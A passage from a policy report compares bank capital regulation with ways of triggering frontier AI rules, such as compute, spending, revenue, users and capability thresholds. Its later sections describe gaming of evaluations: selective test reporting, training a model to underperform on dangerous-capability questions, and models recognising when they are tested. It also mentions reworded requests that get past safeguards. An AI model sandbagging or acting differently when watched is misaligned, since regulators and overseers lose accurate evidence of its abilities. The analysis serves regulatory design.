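| 1,000 | 0.20 | 1 + 0.02 = 1.02 | Detailed |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1 + 0.00 = 1.00 | Detailed |

The errors are averages across the ten types, in squared percentage points, and leave out noise. The rules have equal error at about 175 loans of each type. This calculation assumes that loans default independently, but real loans tend to default together in recessions, so a bank needs considerably more loans, over more years, before the detailed rule has the smaller error.

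Aikman and colleagues ran a more realistic version. They took corporate default rates from 1920 to 2011, cut them into ten-year blocks and shuffled these into 100 artificial histories, each 100,000 years long. They then applied three capital rules to a loan portfolio like a large British bank's. Two used fixed weights: the flat weight of Basel I and the standard weights of Basel II, which depend on credit ratings. The third imitated an internal model that estimated default rates from the previous five years.

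With either set of fixed weights, the bank always had enough capital to cover its losses. With the modelled rule, it fell short in about 1% of years, ten times as often as the rule's designers intended. This happened because a few calm years lowered the estimated default rates, which lowered the required capital. The modelled rule also required about a third less capital on average, which explains some of the difference. But the standard weights still did better after Aikman and colleagues rescaled them to require as much capital on average as the modelled rule.

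The modelled rule did better on the riskiest loans, where defaults are common enough to learn from. Losses on these exceeded capital in about 6% of years, compared with 30% under Basel I, though the model needed two to three times as much capital. Its performance on the whole portfolio also improved with more data, and it met its target with about 20 years' worth. When a floor stopped each estimated default rate from falling below half its historical average, the model had no shortfalls on loans rated from AA to B and generally needed less capital than the fixed weights. A detailed rule with a crude minimum therefore did better than either kind of rule alone, at least for these loans.

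### Objections and later evidence

The result for the 100 global banks is weaker evidence against internal models than it seems. Aikman and colleagues repeated the test with 116 banks, 42 of which failed, and the leverage ratio again did better. But they point out that banks still reported their 2006 ratios under Basel I, which had only a few broad risk classes. The test therefore compared a very simple measure with a fairly simple one, and it can't show how well Basel II's detailed weights would have predicted failure.

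In a commentary also titled *The Dog and the Frisbee*, De Gregorio argues that the leverage ratio predicted failure mainly because most regulators weren't limiting it. Once regulators set a minimum for a ratio, every bank takes care to stay above it, and the ratio becomes less informative. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) found some support for this in data on 76 large banks. The risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor in North America, where regulators already limited leverage, while the leverage ratio was better elsewhere. They caution that the regions may also have differed in other ways.

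De Gregorio likes simple rules but doubts that regulators can learn the right ones. A dog learns to catch frisbees by missing many of them, but large financial crises happen once or twice a century, which gives regulators few chances to learn. De Gregorio would build regulation around a few simple limits, with detailed rules to complement them.

Simple rules can also be badly wrong. Noss and Murphy, in *The Dog and the Boomerang*, describe a rule that the Basel Committee applied in 2012 to large portfolios of interest-rate derivatives. The rule set required capital at a fixed percentage of the contracts' face value, even though many of the contracts cancelled each other out. As a result, portfolios that had never suffered a serious loss needed enormous amounts of capital.

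For example, suppose a bank gains 10 on one contract if the four-year interest rate rises by a point, and loses 9 on another if the ten-year rate rises by a point. When both rates rise together, the bank gains 1. A simple rule that adds up the two positions regardless of direction puts the risk at 19, which is far too high in most years. An equally simple rule that lets them cancel completely puts it at 1, which is dangerously low because the bank would lose 19 if the four-year rate fell by a point while the ten-year rate rose by one. The rule that replaced the 2012 method sorts exposures into three groups by maturity and gives only partial credit for offsets between groups. Noss and Murphy call this "appropriately complex" because it has enough parameters to reflect how the portfolio works, but few enough that regulators can set them sensibly.

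Later Bank of England research mostly favours using several measures together. Buckmann and colleagues tested a rule that flags a bank if its leverage ratio, risk-weighted ratio or stable funding (deposits and other money that is unlikely to leave within a year) falls below a set limit. To catch 85% of the banks that later failed, a regulator using only the leverage ratio would have needed a limit of 5%. With all three measures, a leverage limit of 4.15% was enough, the other limits could also be lower, and the rule raised fewer false alarms. The leverage ratio alone did just as well when the aim was to catch fewer than 80% of failures, but regulators usually want to catch more than that.

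Regulators can combine measures without a complicated formula. Aikman and colleagues built a decision tree with four yes-or-no questions, the first of which flags any bank with a leverage ratio below about 4.1%. That question alone would have flagged the Swiss bank UBS, at 1.7%, however good its other figures. The tree caught 82% of the banks that failed but also flagged half of those that survived. It missed the American bank Wachovia, which had respectable ratios and a lot of subprime mortgages. When tested on banks that weren't used to build them, similar trees did about as well as a standard regression that weighed all the same indicators together.

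Aikman, Haldane and colleagues (2018) likewise found, in *Rethinking financial stability*, that a combination of measures works better than any one alone.

### Few past failures and unknown probabilities

These studies suggest that a simple rule tends to do better than a detailed one when regulators have few past failures to learn from, the probabilities are unknown, the detailed rule has many parameters to estimate, and the simple measure still tracks the harm. The first three conditions don't help without the last. For example, the number of branches a bank has is easy to measure, but it would be a poor basis for capital requirements because it doesn't track the bank's risk of failure well.

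Frontier AI has even fewer failures to learn from than banking. Frontier models have caused few if any disasters on the scale that the American laws and bills call catastrophic, but a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that 100 models had each been in use for three years without a catastrophe. If each model had a 1% chance of causing one each year, a record that clean would still occur about one time in twenty, even though the 100 models would cause one catastrophe a year on average. The actual record is even weaker evidence, because new models are more capable than the ones that produced most of it.

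This condition therefore counts strongly against any rule that depends on a numerical estimate of the chance of catastrophe, such as the FRONTIER Act's test, which weighs benefits against risks. The five-indicator model already did worse than a flat guess when it had about five failures to learn from.

But simple rules need some data too. Haldane and Madouros calculated that a leverage ratio of about 4% would have struck the best balance between missed failures and false alarms, and that preventing failures among the largest banks would have taken more than 7%. They could calculate these figures only because they had a list of failed banks. The shortage of AI catastrophes is a good reason to distrust elaborate risk estimates, but it also means nobody has a similar list to help legislators choose between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

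Regulators have more evidence on smaller incidents, such as the losses of control in testing that California's complaint describes. With enough such reports, analysts could estimate how often containment fails and perhaps identify which precautions reduce failures. They would still not know how likely a failure is to end in disaster.

The probabilities of AI catastrophes are also unknown in Knight's sense. Aikman and colleagues had more than ninety years of data on corporate defaults, including the Depression. AI has no comparable record, and even a long one would be a poor guide because the models, the people who might misuse them and society's defences all keep changing.

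The simulated bank got into trouble because its model gave lower estimates of risk after calm years. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by relaxing security requirements after a few years in which nobody stole a model. A fixed minimum would avoid this, so uncertainty about the probabilities favours fixed precautions. A regulator could equally impose these precautions on every model that passes a certain hacking test, so the argument doesn't show that compute should determine who has to take them.

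### Many parameters

Frontier AI mostly doesn't meet this condition. Detailed AI rules can be long, but they contain few numbers that anyone has to estimate from past disasters. The EU's Code of Practice has no formula for risk. OpenAI's High tier for cybersecurity, which uses three kinds of test, is closer to the bank decision tree than to an internal model with thousands of parameters. Long procedures may be expensive and tedious, but they don't produce the kind of estimation error that made the five-indicator model fail.

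Testers make many choices, but they use judgment rather than fitting those choices to a short record of catastrophes. Their judgment may be poor or self-serving, which is a different problem from the one Haldane and Madouros identified.

Regulators could still recreate the banks' problem. Suppose an agency combined fifty benchmark scores into a single risk index and chose the weights to match past incidents. Because there have been almost no serious incidents, countless sets of weights would fit the record perfectly but produce different risk scores for the next model. The index would probably be less reliable than a few plain tiers, even though it would look more scientific.

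### A crude measure that tracks the harm

The comparison with the leverage ratio is weakest on this condition. That ratio directly measures how large a loss a bank can absorb, and Haldane and Madouros showed that it helped predict failures among large banks. Compute is only an input to capability, and nobody has tested whether it predicts harm.

An equivalent test would record the compute and evaluation results of 100 models at release, then check years later how well each measure had predicted which models did serious damage. That isn't possible yet because hardly any models have done serious damage. A rough version using lesser harms, such as confirmed cases of serious misuse per million users, would still be useful. The incident reports that the new state laws require could supply some of the data. Researchers would need to interpret the results carefully, because a company that looks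 harder for misuse will find more of it.

Even if compute tracks harm across all models, it may not distinguish well among the most advanced ones. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP might catch nearly every dangerous model but also most of the harmless frontier models. These false alarms are tolerable if the threshold only triggers an evaluation. Buckmann and colleagues argue that scrutinising a sound bank by mistake harms society much less than missing one that is about to fail, and the same is true of evaluating a harmless AI model. Under a cap, however, each false alarm stops everyone from training a useful model. The link between compute and harm is therefore probably strong enough to justify a trigger, but it is too uncertain to justify a cap, unless one thinks, as Scher and colleagues do, that the danger is extinction.

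Measuring compute also leaves out safeguards, much as the 2012 derivatives rule left out offsetting contracts. Noss and Murphy's example suggests giving partial credit for safeguards. Full credit would be risky because safeguards can fail together, as when one cleverly worded request gets past both a model's training to refuse and the filter that checks its answers. A developer with strong safeguards might face looser limits on who can use its model but still have to meet the full security requirements.

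### What evaluators can observe directly

Bank stress tests are calculations that depend on estimates of how borrowers and markets would behave, because supervisors can't put a bank through a financial crisis to see whether it survives. But an AI evaluator can watch whether a model breaks into a mock network, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

Repeated attempts make the result precise. If a model succeeds in 30 of 100 independent attempts, the standard error of its 30% success rate is about 4.6 percentage points. With 1,000 attempts at the same success rate, it falls to about 1.4 points. The estimation error that made detailed bank models unreliable is therefore small here, and developers can reduce it further by running more attempts. Bias is the bigger worry, because the mock network may be easier or harder to attack than a real one, and more attempts won't fix that. Simple rules beat detailed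 ones in the bank studies by accepting some bias in return for much less variance, which is a poor trade when the detailed measure already has little variance.

A test that finds a dangerous ability also deserves more weight than one that finds none. A model that breaks into a realistic network has the ability to do so, but one that fails may either lack the ability or not have been pushed hard enough by the testers. A regulator could account for this with an either-or rule like the one Buckmann and colleagues tested. Extra duties would apply to any model that exceeded a compute threshold or showed a dangerous ability, and a reassuring test result would not cancel the duties triggered by the threshold. The EU partly follows this approach, since the Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP, but it also lets providers use benchmark scores to argue that the extra duties should not apply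 to them. A strict either-or rule would impose duties on a larger number of harmless models, just as the bank decision tree flagged half of the banks that survived.

Evaluators have no comparable test for some dangers. They can't watch a model gradually escape human control over several years of use, and they can't test for a danger nobody has thought of. Any detailed estimate of such dangers would be little more than a guess, so the bank evidence supports fixed precautions most strongly for them and least for hacking, where evaluators can measure the ability itself.

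## What should decide who is regulated: compute, spending, revenue, users or capability

Any frontier AI law has to specify which developers it applies to. Legislators have used or considered five criteria: training compute, spending on AI, revenue, number of users and tested capability. Thresholds based on these criteria determine who must follow the rules, but developers are still allowed to exceed them.

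A good trigger tracks danger, and developers can tell in time whether they have crossed it. Outsiders can also check whether a developer has crossed it, and a developer can't easily stay below it while remaining just as dangerous. None of the five measures does well on all four criteria.

| Measure | Does it track danger? | Can the developer know it in time? | Can an outsider check it? | Is it costly to manipulate? |
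|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely | Yes, before training | Partly, through cloud companies and data centres | Fairly, though developers can argue about what counts |
| AI spending | Loosely | Yes, from the budget | Yes, with access to the accounts | Fairly, though developers can argue about which costs are for AI |
| Revenue | Barely | Only once sales begin | Yes, with access to the accounts | Yes, because staying below the line means giving up sales |
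| Users | Well for everyday harms, barely for catastrophes | Only after release | Roughly, because the company holds the data | Fairly, though the company may choose which users to count |
| Capability | Best of the five | Only once there is a model to test | Yes, with access to the model | Not if the developer runs the tests itself |

### What the California Report recommended

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost of at least $100 million. That month he also asked a group of academics what to do instead.

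*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advises legislators to start from the purpose of the law. A law meant to spare start-ups can use revenue or the number of employees. A hacking test makes more sense if the worry is that criminals will misuse a model's hacking ability, and the law should count users if the worry is disruption from a product that everybody relies on. The report then turns to practical matters, such as how early anyone can measure the quantity and whether outsiders can verify it. It cites as a warning an earlier AI law in New York that let each company decide whether the law applied to it, and there was little sign of anyone complying.

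They are sceptical of general measures of company size because small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. Even OpenAI and Anthropic had relatively few employees when the paper was written. A size test could also cover a huge carmaker that was only experimenting with AI. But they object to measures that ignore "the specifics of the AI industry", which does not rule out a test based on a company's AI spending.

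They agree with Heim and Koessler that compute works best as an initial filter and shouldn't be used alone. They add that models for different media, such as text and video, need very different amounts of compute, so one threshold can't suit them all, and that compute doesn't show how a developer distributes a model or who uses it.

Bommasani and colleagues find capability tests and user counts more promising for safety laws, because they are closer to what such laws are meant to control. But experts haven't agreed which tests to trust, and a developer that lets anyone download its model may not know how many people use it.

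Some of this advice is now in California law. According to the text in the AGORA archive, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and aim for ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that a developer can apply before it starts training. Unfortunately, these criteria don't include resistance to manipulation, and a definition can be simple and easy to verify but still easy to get around.

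### Regulating the company rather than the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that legislators should stop trying to define dangerous models and instead regulate the large companies that build them. Their sample wording for a trigger would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

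They argue, in part, that training compute is hard to define. If a training run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, it is unclear whether the repeated computation counts twice. It is also unclear whether a model trained below the threshold should count if it uses a more efficient design that a model above the threshold invented. Legislators could settle these questions, but different states might settle them differently, and developers would have a reason to push for answers that kept them below the threshold. A spending total avoids some of these problems because it includes what the developer paid for both the crashed run and the research that produced the new design.

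A compute threshold also misses some capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold.

They don't want to use capability as the trigger either. If a law applied only to developers whose models had shown a dangerous ability, a developer could avoid it by not testing for one. This is a serious problem when developers do their own testing. It mostly goes away if a government body runs the same tests on every model above a fairly low compute threshold, because developers could no longer avoid the law by choosing not to test.

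Ball and Ramakrishnan's most persuasive argument is that some risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that a developer relies on for safety. They also imagine a developer with two models, one that can act on its own for long periods but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and another that has this knowledge but is otherwise weak. An evaluator who looked at each model separately might pass both, even though the developer could combine them into something much more dangerous.

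They compare this with the difference between drugs and banking. A manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve one drug at a time. Banks offer their services continuously, and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. US regulators therefore apply many banking and insurance rules to the firm as a whole. An AI developer is more like a bank, since it keeps updating its models, changing their safeguards and connecting them to new tools.

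The comparison with banks is weaker on size, because a bank's size roughly limits the losses it can cause, while neither an AI developer's size nor its training compute limits the harm it could do. If a company of forty people published a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the number of victims would not depend on the company's budget.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this is a real gap, but reply that even if dangerous abilities spread to small developers, the largest ones will still pose risks of their own and need their own rules. If only a manageable number of smaller firms could build such models, a second company-based law might cover them. If a great many could, they admit they have no very good answer. They think strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work, so they would at least spend heavily on protecting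 critical infrastructure.

Their reply shows why a large company needs special rules, but it doesn't settle what to do about the company of forty. The sensible compromise is to use different triggers for different duties. Company size is a suitable trigger for rules about vetting staff, guarding research secrets and using models internally, because the risks they address come from how a company operates. A duty to test a model for biological dangers before release should depend on the model, whoever built it.

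### From revenue to spending

American laws and bills have mostly combined the two approaches. A compute threshold determines which developers count as "frontier", and each company's finances determine how much it has to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step.

SB 53 sets its thresholds at 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue during the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold have light duties. They must report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a short notice with each new model covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only developers above both thresholds must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds for their main duties.

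California's legislators recognized this gap. They included a finding in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

The first federal draft would have widened the gap. U.S. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft in June. It kept the $500 million threshold for large developers, who would have had to hire a licensed verifier, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But it also exempted developers with less than $50 million in annual revenue from all duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists this exemption among the draft's departures from the state laws. A developer with no sales could have trained the most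 capable model in the world without having to report losing control of it. This exemption is hard to defend, because an incident report takes little effort and the government needs the information just as much when the developer earns little.

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which sets no minimum revenue for the basic duties and adds a spending test for the heavier ones. The House bill creates three tiers, all of which require a model above 10^26 FLOP.

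| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, public registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Licensed verifier |

These figures are three-year totals that include affiliates, so the thresholds are easier to meet than they look. The large tier requires average revenue of about $17 million a year and average AI spending of about $333 million a year. The very large tier requires about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion. A company with $600 million in annual revenue would have needed a licensed verifier under the June draft, but under the FRONTIER Act it would need only the yearly audit.

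Under the FRONTIER Act, the totals are also recalculated on the first day of every month. A developer whose sales rose sharply in February 2027 would stay out of SB 53's upper tier until January 2028, but it could enter a higher tier under the FRONTIER Act the month after it crossed the threshold. It would then normally have 90 days to publish its framework.

### What the spending test adds

The spending test answers the California Report's objection to general measures of size, because it keeps companies that are large for reasons unrelated to AI out of the stricter tier. If the carmaker in the earlier example had $100 billion in annual revenue, spent $200 million on AI over three years and trained one model just above 10^26 FLOP, it would be a large frontier developer under SB 53 but would have only the basic duties under the FRONTIER Act.

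Screening out companies like this also let the sponsors set a much lower revenue threshold. A laboratory that earned $100 million and spent $3 billion over three years would be too small for the upper tier of SB 53 but would count as large under the FRONTIER Act. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, made the more familiar argument that tying the rules to substantial investment in AI would spare smaller innovators.

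The bill defines AI spending broadly, to include the cost of developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company records it in its accounts. If a developer pays $2 billion for training chips and its accountants spread the cost over five years, its yearly expenses go up by only $400 million, but the whole $2 billion counts towards the test. Developers therefore can't make their AI spending look smaller by spreading it over several years. A harder problem is that developers often use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and the bill doesn't explain how to divide the cost.

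A developer has to pass both the spending test and the revenue test to enter a higher tier, so one with less than $50 million in sales over three years would stay in the lowest tier even if it had spent $20 billion. The LessWrong commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the spending test as a way to catch laboratories with modest revenue and enormous spending. It suggests that the public may learn something about Safe Superintelligence, a secretive start-up it values at $32 billion, but that would happen only if the start-up also had enough revenue.

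Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, calls this a loophole. He would put a developer in the very large tier if it met either test. That would cover a research laboratory with huge spending and no sales, but the carmaker would once again need a licensed verifier because it sells a lot of cars.

The spending test alone would be better because it would cover the laboratory and leave out the carmaker. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an audit, so the usual reason for a revenue test, that a company without sales can't afford to comply, doesn't apply.

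Any test of company size gives developers a reason to split themselves up. Ball and Ramakrishnan aren't very worried about this, because courts and regulators have long dealt with similar tricks. Courts can disregard a sham corporate structure, and bank regulators can treat companies under common control as one. With so few companies at the frontier, an attempt to hide $1 billion of spending among several subsidiaries would also be fairly obvious.

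The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates, but its definition, read literally, covers only companies connected "through an intermediary", so a subsidiary that the developer owned directly might not count. A judge would probably try to avoid that result. The sponsors could remove the doubt by copying SB 53's definition, which covers direct and indirect control.

### Counting users

The EU has now applied a user threshold to a leading AI product. Its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, imposes its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a Very Large Online Search Engine in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, published on 31 August 2026. OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce the service's risks, pay for independent audits and give access to data.

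The European Commission had to decide whether ChatGPT, which writes its own answers where an ordinary search engine lists links, counts as a search engine at all. Its user count was never in much doubt, since OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026) reported in February that the Commission hoped to decide in the first quarter of 2026, but it took until the end of August. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and reasoned that it qualifies because it responds to users' queries, including by searching the web.

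OpenAI then had until the end of December to comply, so the stricter duties will take effect about fourteen months after the company reported a figure nearly three times the threshold. That is slow for a product that changes every few weeks, and would be far too slow for a law meant to prevent a catastrophe.

PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) points out that the Commission relied on figures the companies had declared themselves. Outsiders can estimate a website's traffic only roughly. A rough estimate would have been enough for ChatGPT, whose latest figure was more than three times the threshold, but it wouldn't settle a dispute over a service that declared 44 million users.

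A company can also report a lower number by counting only some of its users. The 159.1 million are the people who use ChatGPT's search function, which accounts for only part of its total use, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). There is no suggestion that OpenAI chose this count to avoid the law. But a smaller company with a similar product could fall above or below the threshold depending on which functions it included.

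User counts are a reasonable basis for rules about harms that grow with use. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice to one user in 10,000, it harms 100 people when it has a million users and 10,000 when it has 100 million. User counts are a poor basis for rules about pathogens, where a single user may be enough to cause harm, and they are no use for a model that a developer runs only internally.

Bommasani and colleagues explain that when the Commission considers designating a model below the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP compute threshold, 10,000 registered business users are enough to show that the model has a high impact on the EU market.

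### Three developers under each trigger

One invented developer is a start-up that has earned $20 million in total over the past three years. Another is an app company that runs a popular AI search assistant on a fairly small model of its own.

| | Large laboratory | Start-up | App company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for its largest model | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| AI spending, past 36 months | $60 billion | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
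| Revenue, last calendar year | $25 billion | At most $20 million | $900 million |
| Monthly users in the EU | 150 million | 50,000 | 60 million |

They would come out as follows.

| Law or proposal | Large laboratory | Start-up | App company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Full duties | Full duties once it sells the model in the EU | None, unless the Commission designates the model |
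| SB 53 | Full duties | Light duties | None |
| June 2026 draft | Full duties | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large tier | Lowest tier | None |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Covered | Covered only in a year when it spends or plans to spend over $1 billion | Not covered |
| Digital Services Act | Strictest duties, if it offers a search engine or platform | No strictest-tier duties | Strictest duties |

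The large laboratory never escapes, and almost any sensible trigger would catch it. The choice of measure matters much more for the other two.

The start-up's model used twenty times the EU's compute threshold and twice the American one, but the company hardly sells anything. Under SB 53, it could release the model for anyone to download and would have to publish little more than a notice of the model's languages and intended uses. The FRONTIER Act would require a somewhat longer report, including any risk assessments done under the developer's safety framework. But only large developers need a framework, so the start-up could leave that part blank.

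Revenue is a particularly bad guide here. A developer that publishes its model's files for free earns nothing from them, but can never recall them. A small difference in sales would also have changed the result. If the start-up had earned $20 million in each of the three years, its $60 million total would have put it in the FRONTIER Act's large tier, even with the same model and spending.

King's either-or rule wouldn't catch the start-up, because King proposes it only for the very large tier and the start-up has spent far less than $10 billion. Applying the spending test alone to the large tier would catch it, and the start-up would then have to write a framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger wouldn't catch the start-up if it spent evenly, at $500 million a year.

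SB 1047's cost test would also have given an odd result, covering the start-up's model at 2024 prices but not at current ones. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the training run would have cost about $140 million in 2024 and would cost about $70 million now.

Anthropic's draft bill would count the start-up's model as a frontier model, because the bill sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks objected to that threshold in October, according to 24/7 Wall St., arguing that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups.

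None of the American laws and bills in the table covers the app company, because its model falls below their compute threshold, even though its revenue is well above $500 million. This is mostly the right result, because these laws are about catastrophes, and a popular search assistant built on a modest model is more likely to mislead people than to help them build a weapon. The Digital Services Act is better suited to that harm, and it covers the company because the product is a search engine. If the product were a private companion chatbot that neither searched the web nor let users share content, the Act might not cover the company either, even with the same 60 million users.

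Excluding a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be the wrong result if it turned out to be unusually good at hacking. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power applies only to frontier models, so the Secretary of Commerce could not use it to suspend this model, however dangerous it was. In the EU, the Commission could at least designate the model.

King's other proposal would help with this. The Commerce Department would choose rigorous benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on at least one of them would count as a frontier model, whatever its compute. Someone would have to run those benchmarks on models from companies with no duty to cooperate. The department could test the app company's model, which anyone can use, but not a model that a developer kept to itself.

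## How each kind of rule is gamed and where the risk moves

Developers have a reason to stay below thresholds and pass tests. Some will game a rule or test by meeting its letter while leaving the risk in place. Others will shift the risk by moving the activity to a form or place that the rule doesn't measure. Under publish-and-follow laws, a developer can also promise very little to begin with. Banks have found ways around both kinds of capital rule.

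In 2013 the Basel Committee published the results of an exercise in which 32 large banks ran their internal models on the same hypothetical loans. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, differences between models could move the reported ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction, though most of the banks were within one point. Some of this was honest disagreement, but a bank whose model gave low risk weights needed less capital, so it had little reason to look for errors in it.

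The leverage ratio has the opposite problem, because it requires as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang found in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (2017) that European banks constrained by the ratio moved somewhat towards riskier assets. They also estimated that the extra capital more than made up for the added risk, so highly indebted banks became less likely to get into distress.

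### Capability that a compute count misses

A model can gain ability by using more computing power when it runs, by training on a stronger model's outputs, or through better algorithms. A count of its training operations largely misses these gains.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's threshold, a revoked US executive order and Britain's non-statutory approach, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to the computing done when a model is used. Adding this computing to the training total wouldn't help, because a user with one hard problem gets the benefit of a long answer while the total barely changes. Writing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens of reasoning. It would have to write fifty million answers of that length to reach 10^25 FLOP.

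Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that computes for longer before answering. This hundredfold saving is only an illustration, and Ruiloba Portilla's comparisons suggest a saving closer to tenfold on some tasks. Regulators could instead try to monitor how people use models. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting use, and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. But none would be adequate against a well-resourced government running the model itself.

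The second source is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, has it write a trillion tokens of worked solutions, and includes these in the training data of a much smaller model. Writing the solutions might take 4 × 10^23 FLOP and training the small model 3 × 10^24. Under a rule that counts both, the small model's total is only 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, because the rule leaves out the large model's training. The small model won't match the large one at everything, but it may be much better at the subject of those solutions than one would expect from its total.

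Legislators could add the teacher's training compute to the student's, but that rule would cover too many models. Even a tiny model that a hobbyist trained on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would exceed the threshold.

### Deliberate avoidance and ordinary cost-cutting

Better algorithms are the third source, and developers would look for them without any regulation. Dean Ball based an objection on this in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024). US banking law also applies stricter rules above a certain size, but banks generally want to grow, so the threshold works against that. AI developers, by contrast, already try to get the same result with less compute because it is a cost, and a threshold gives them one more reason. Ball's example is a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly an eighteenth of the parameters.

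Ball is right about the direction of the incentive, but its strength depends on what crossing the threshold requires of a developer. The large laboratory in the last section's example, with a model at 3 × 10^27 FLOP, would have to cut its training compute thirtyfold to escape a trigger at 10^26. No company would give up its lead to avoid publishing a safety framework. It would more likely spend any savings from better algorithms on a larger run. Deliberate avoidance is therefore mainly a problem just above the trigger, where a developer might trim a run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP and lose very little.

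A cap at the same number would be much more tempting to get around. Developers at the limit could make progress only through sources of ability that the cap doesn't count, so the best engineers in the industry would work on those. Scher and colleagues evidently expect this, since their treaty would also restrict research on algorithms.

It is tempting to deal with avoidance as tax law often does, by disregarding arrangements whose main purpose is to escape the rule. This would catch a developer whose emails discuss how to stay under 10^26. It wouldn't catch one that chose an efficient design to save $20 million on chips, and that developer's model could be just as dangerous. Since the two are hard to tell apart and pose the same risk, a regulator does better with a remedy that ignores motive. The European Commission's power to designate a capable model below 10^25 FLOP is one, and King's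 proposal to classify models by benchmark score is another. Neither depends on why the developer used so little compute. (Compute needs also fall over time for everyone, which is a separate reason for revising thresholds.)

### Selective testing and training towards the test

Those remedies depend on evaluations, which developers can game too. A developer that runs its own tests can choose which ones to run, how many attempts to allow and which results to report.

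Suppose a model belongs in a stricter tier if it succeeds at least half the time, and its true success rate is 60%. A test of 20 attempts will wrongly put it below the threshold about 13% of the time. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the chance of a wrong result rises to about 49%, even though the reported score is genuine. A rule that fixed the number of attempts in advance, or required the developer to give an auditor the logs of every run, would prevent this with little extra work.

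A developer could also test the model with less computing power or fewer tools than its customers will have. Evaluation rules, like compute thresholds, can therefore fail to account for computing power at the time of use. This gap is easier to close in an evaluation, because the evaluator can repeat the test with the most computing power that any customer can buy.

Training towards the test is harder to spot. *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑* (鲍) relays a Bloomberg report that some Google employees found Gemini 4 weaker at real programming than its benchmark scores implied. Other employees disagreed, and Google called the criticism inaccurate. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covers the same dispute. Whoever is right, customers compare models by their benchmark scores, so every developer has a reason to optimise for those scores.

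Developers want high scores on some safety tests and low scores on others. A developer could raise its score on a test of safeguards by training the model to refuse the kinds of request that appear in the test, even if the model still answers the same requests when they are reworded. Training might also lower the score on a test of dangerous abilities, by teaching the model to do badly on familiar questions while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. The best defence in both cases is for outsiders to write new questions and keep them secret until the test.

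### Models that recognise a test

New questions don't help if the model can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected official emissions tests and reduced a car's pollution during them. An AI model can learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour that depends on signs of being scored. Researchers call a model's ability to detect these signs evaluation awareness. Banking has no exact equivalent, since a loan's risk doesn't fall while an examiner reviews it.

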